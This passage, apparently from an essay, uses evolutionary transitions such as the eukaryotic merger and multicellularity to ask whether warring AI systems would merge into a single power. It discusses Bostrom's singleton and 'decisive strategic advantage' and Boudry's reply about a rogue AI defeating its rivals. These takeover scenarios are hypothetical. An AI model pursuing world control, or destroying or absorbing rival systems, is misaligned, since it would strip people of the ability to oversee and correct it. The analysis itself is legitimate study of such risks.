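*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers transitions that begin within a single lineage, whereas in the usual account separate lineages join. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces something new that then becomes part of how the lineage reproduces. A union of humans and AI could follow this pattern, because humans made AI.

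New lineages sometimes arise inside an organism. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer whose cells pass from one animal to another and now evolve as a separate lineage. The cancer still harms the devils, but Rainey argues that such a lineage could become useful to its host. In experiments with bacteria, mutant cells that had exploited simple groups came to act as the groups' means of reproduction, somewhat like eggs or sperm.

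Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might become one individual. First, a lasting AI system that does not itself reproduce might change which people have children and how many. Second, AI lineages that reproduce might form partnerships with humans, as the ancestors of the eukaryotic cell did with each other. Third, parents might pass AI systems on to their children. Rainey suggested a simple version of this third route in 2023, in which each child receives an AI device loaded with the contents of its parents' devices. He now considers this kind of inheritance the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

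All three routes join people to AI rather than joining AI systems to each other. Rainey's closest example to rival AI systems is about companies, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's AI held the company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy that AI to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar company. Market competition could then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. These companies would be larger rivals, each made up of people and AI.

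In the eukaryotic cell, control went to the nucleus, which came from the archaeon, and not to the mitochondrion. Rainey sees nothing in evolutionary theory to guarantee that whoever starts a transition will end up in control, and he thinks humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. A could likewise propose a merger with B and become the minor partner.

For Rainey, a union becomes a new evolutionary individual only if the union itself reproduces and its offspring inherit its traits. If A and B built M but M never reproduced, it would not qualify, even if it combined their goals perfectly. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what a union of humans and AI would need, beyond evolutionary individuality, to count as a single mind. M would be the reverse case, a single mind that did not belong to an evolving population.

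### Larger rivals

Every major transition on the usual lists produced a population. Rose and Hammerschmidt report in *What do we mean by multicellularity?* that multicellular life arose independently between 13 and 25 times, depending on the definition. The higher number includes any lineage whose cells gather into groups. A stricter definition requires cells to stay connected, communicate and cooperate.

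| Group | Independent origins, stricter definition |
|---|---|
| Animals | 1 |
| Fungi | 3 |
| Algae | 6 |
| Bacteria | Several |

In Rose and Hammerschmidt's account, a group of cells becomes a new unit of selection only when it can reproduce. A successful transition therefore creates many groups, which compete with one another. Animals fight other animals, trees shade out other trees, and ant colonies raid other colonies.

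Biologists know of only one origin of the eukaryotic cell, because all living eukaryotes descend from a common ancestor that already had mitochondria. But this single origin left many survivors. The ancestor's descendants became rivals, and many of them now eat or infect one another. Bacteria and archaea also survived in enormous numbers.

In biology, mergers reduce the number of competitors but reproduction raises it again, which may not happen with AI systems. If 16 microbes merged in pairs, the 8 new cells would soon divide, restoring the number to 16. Repeated mergers among 16 AI factions would instead leave 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. Each merged agent could run a million copies of itself without creating a rival, provided that all the copies pursued the same goal and that the goal did not refer to the copy holding it. New rivals would appear only if the copies' goals diverged or somebody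 built another system.

So the biological record gives no support to the prediction of a single survivor, but it is also weak evidence against one.

### Rare events and missing failures

The single origin of eukaryotes does not show how often mergers between unrelated partners succeed, which is what A and B would need to know. Failed partnerships between microbes leave almost no trace, so nobody can count them. The evidence today would be the same whether only one such partnership ever formed and it succeeded, a success rate of 100 per cent, or a million formed and all but one died out, a rate of one in a million.

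Some mergers may also have lasted a long time before dying out. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium roughly 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that gave plants their chloroplasts. Only a few related species carry this bacterium's descendants. If those species had died out, biologists would probably never have learned of the merger.

The count is also biased because biologists are eukaryotes, so they could never have found fewer than one origin. They would find at least one whether such a merger happens on almost every planet with life or on one in a billion. The origins of multicellularity in fungi and algae are more informative, because people could have existed without most of them. But these were fraternal transitions, in which relatives joined together, and A and B are not relatives.

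Open Forum counts seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years. This slow pace doesn't show that a merger of AI systems A and B would be slow, because part of the delay came from waiting for random mutations, which A and B would not have to do. The evolutionary record doesn't show that a merger is likely either, since microbes had countless attempts and A and B may get only one.

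### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued on other grounds that the world may end up with a single power in charge. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a set of self-enforcing global rules. A and B could therefore create one through a strong enough treaty, and both would survive.

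Bostrom pointed to a long trend in human history from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international institutions. He also expected better surveillance and communication to make a single world order easier to establish and maintain. The trend has been uneven, however. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives an argument that relies less on history. A project that gets far enough ahead in AI may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control of the world. The lead it needs depends on how fast AI is improving. If abilities double every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, and the rival may have no defence.

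The United States held such a lead as the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI system in that position would be more likely to use its lead, partly because it would not have to worry about internal rebellion or disagreement.

Bostrom's argument does not need the biological analogy, because it works even if the leading system destroys or absorbs its rivals instead of joining them in a larger whole. Biology would add only another example of small units forming larger ones, and in biology that process has never left just one individual. The argument also fits A and B less well than it fits an earlier stage of the race. One has 60 per cent of the machines and the other has 40, and they are still at war, so neither has a decisive advantage. If they become a singleton, it will probably be through a treaty or merger, or because one of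 them pulls ahead later.

Boudry, by contrast, finds it implausible that one rogue AI would defeat everyone before they could respond, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, predators rarely kill all their prey, and arms races rarely end in permanent victory. But a parasite that kills every host dies out too, while an AI could do very well without its rivals. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he thinks this case is different because the animals were no match for human intelligence and technology, whereas a rogue AI would face other AI systems. His reply is reasonable if the two sides are close in ability, but it becomes weaker the further one side pulls ahead, because the contest is then more like the one between early humans and those animals.

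If M did end up alone, it would lack the outside competition that helps hold biological groups together. A honeybee colony in which every worker laid her own eggs would lose out to its neighbours, so competition between colonies favours those that suppress cheating. If some of M's parts began to serve their own ends, M could produce fewer telescopes and less forest for centuries without any rival taking advantage. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can slowly correct a population that has adapted to the wrong target, but it could not correct M, which would be a population of one.
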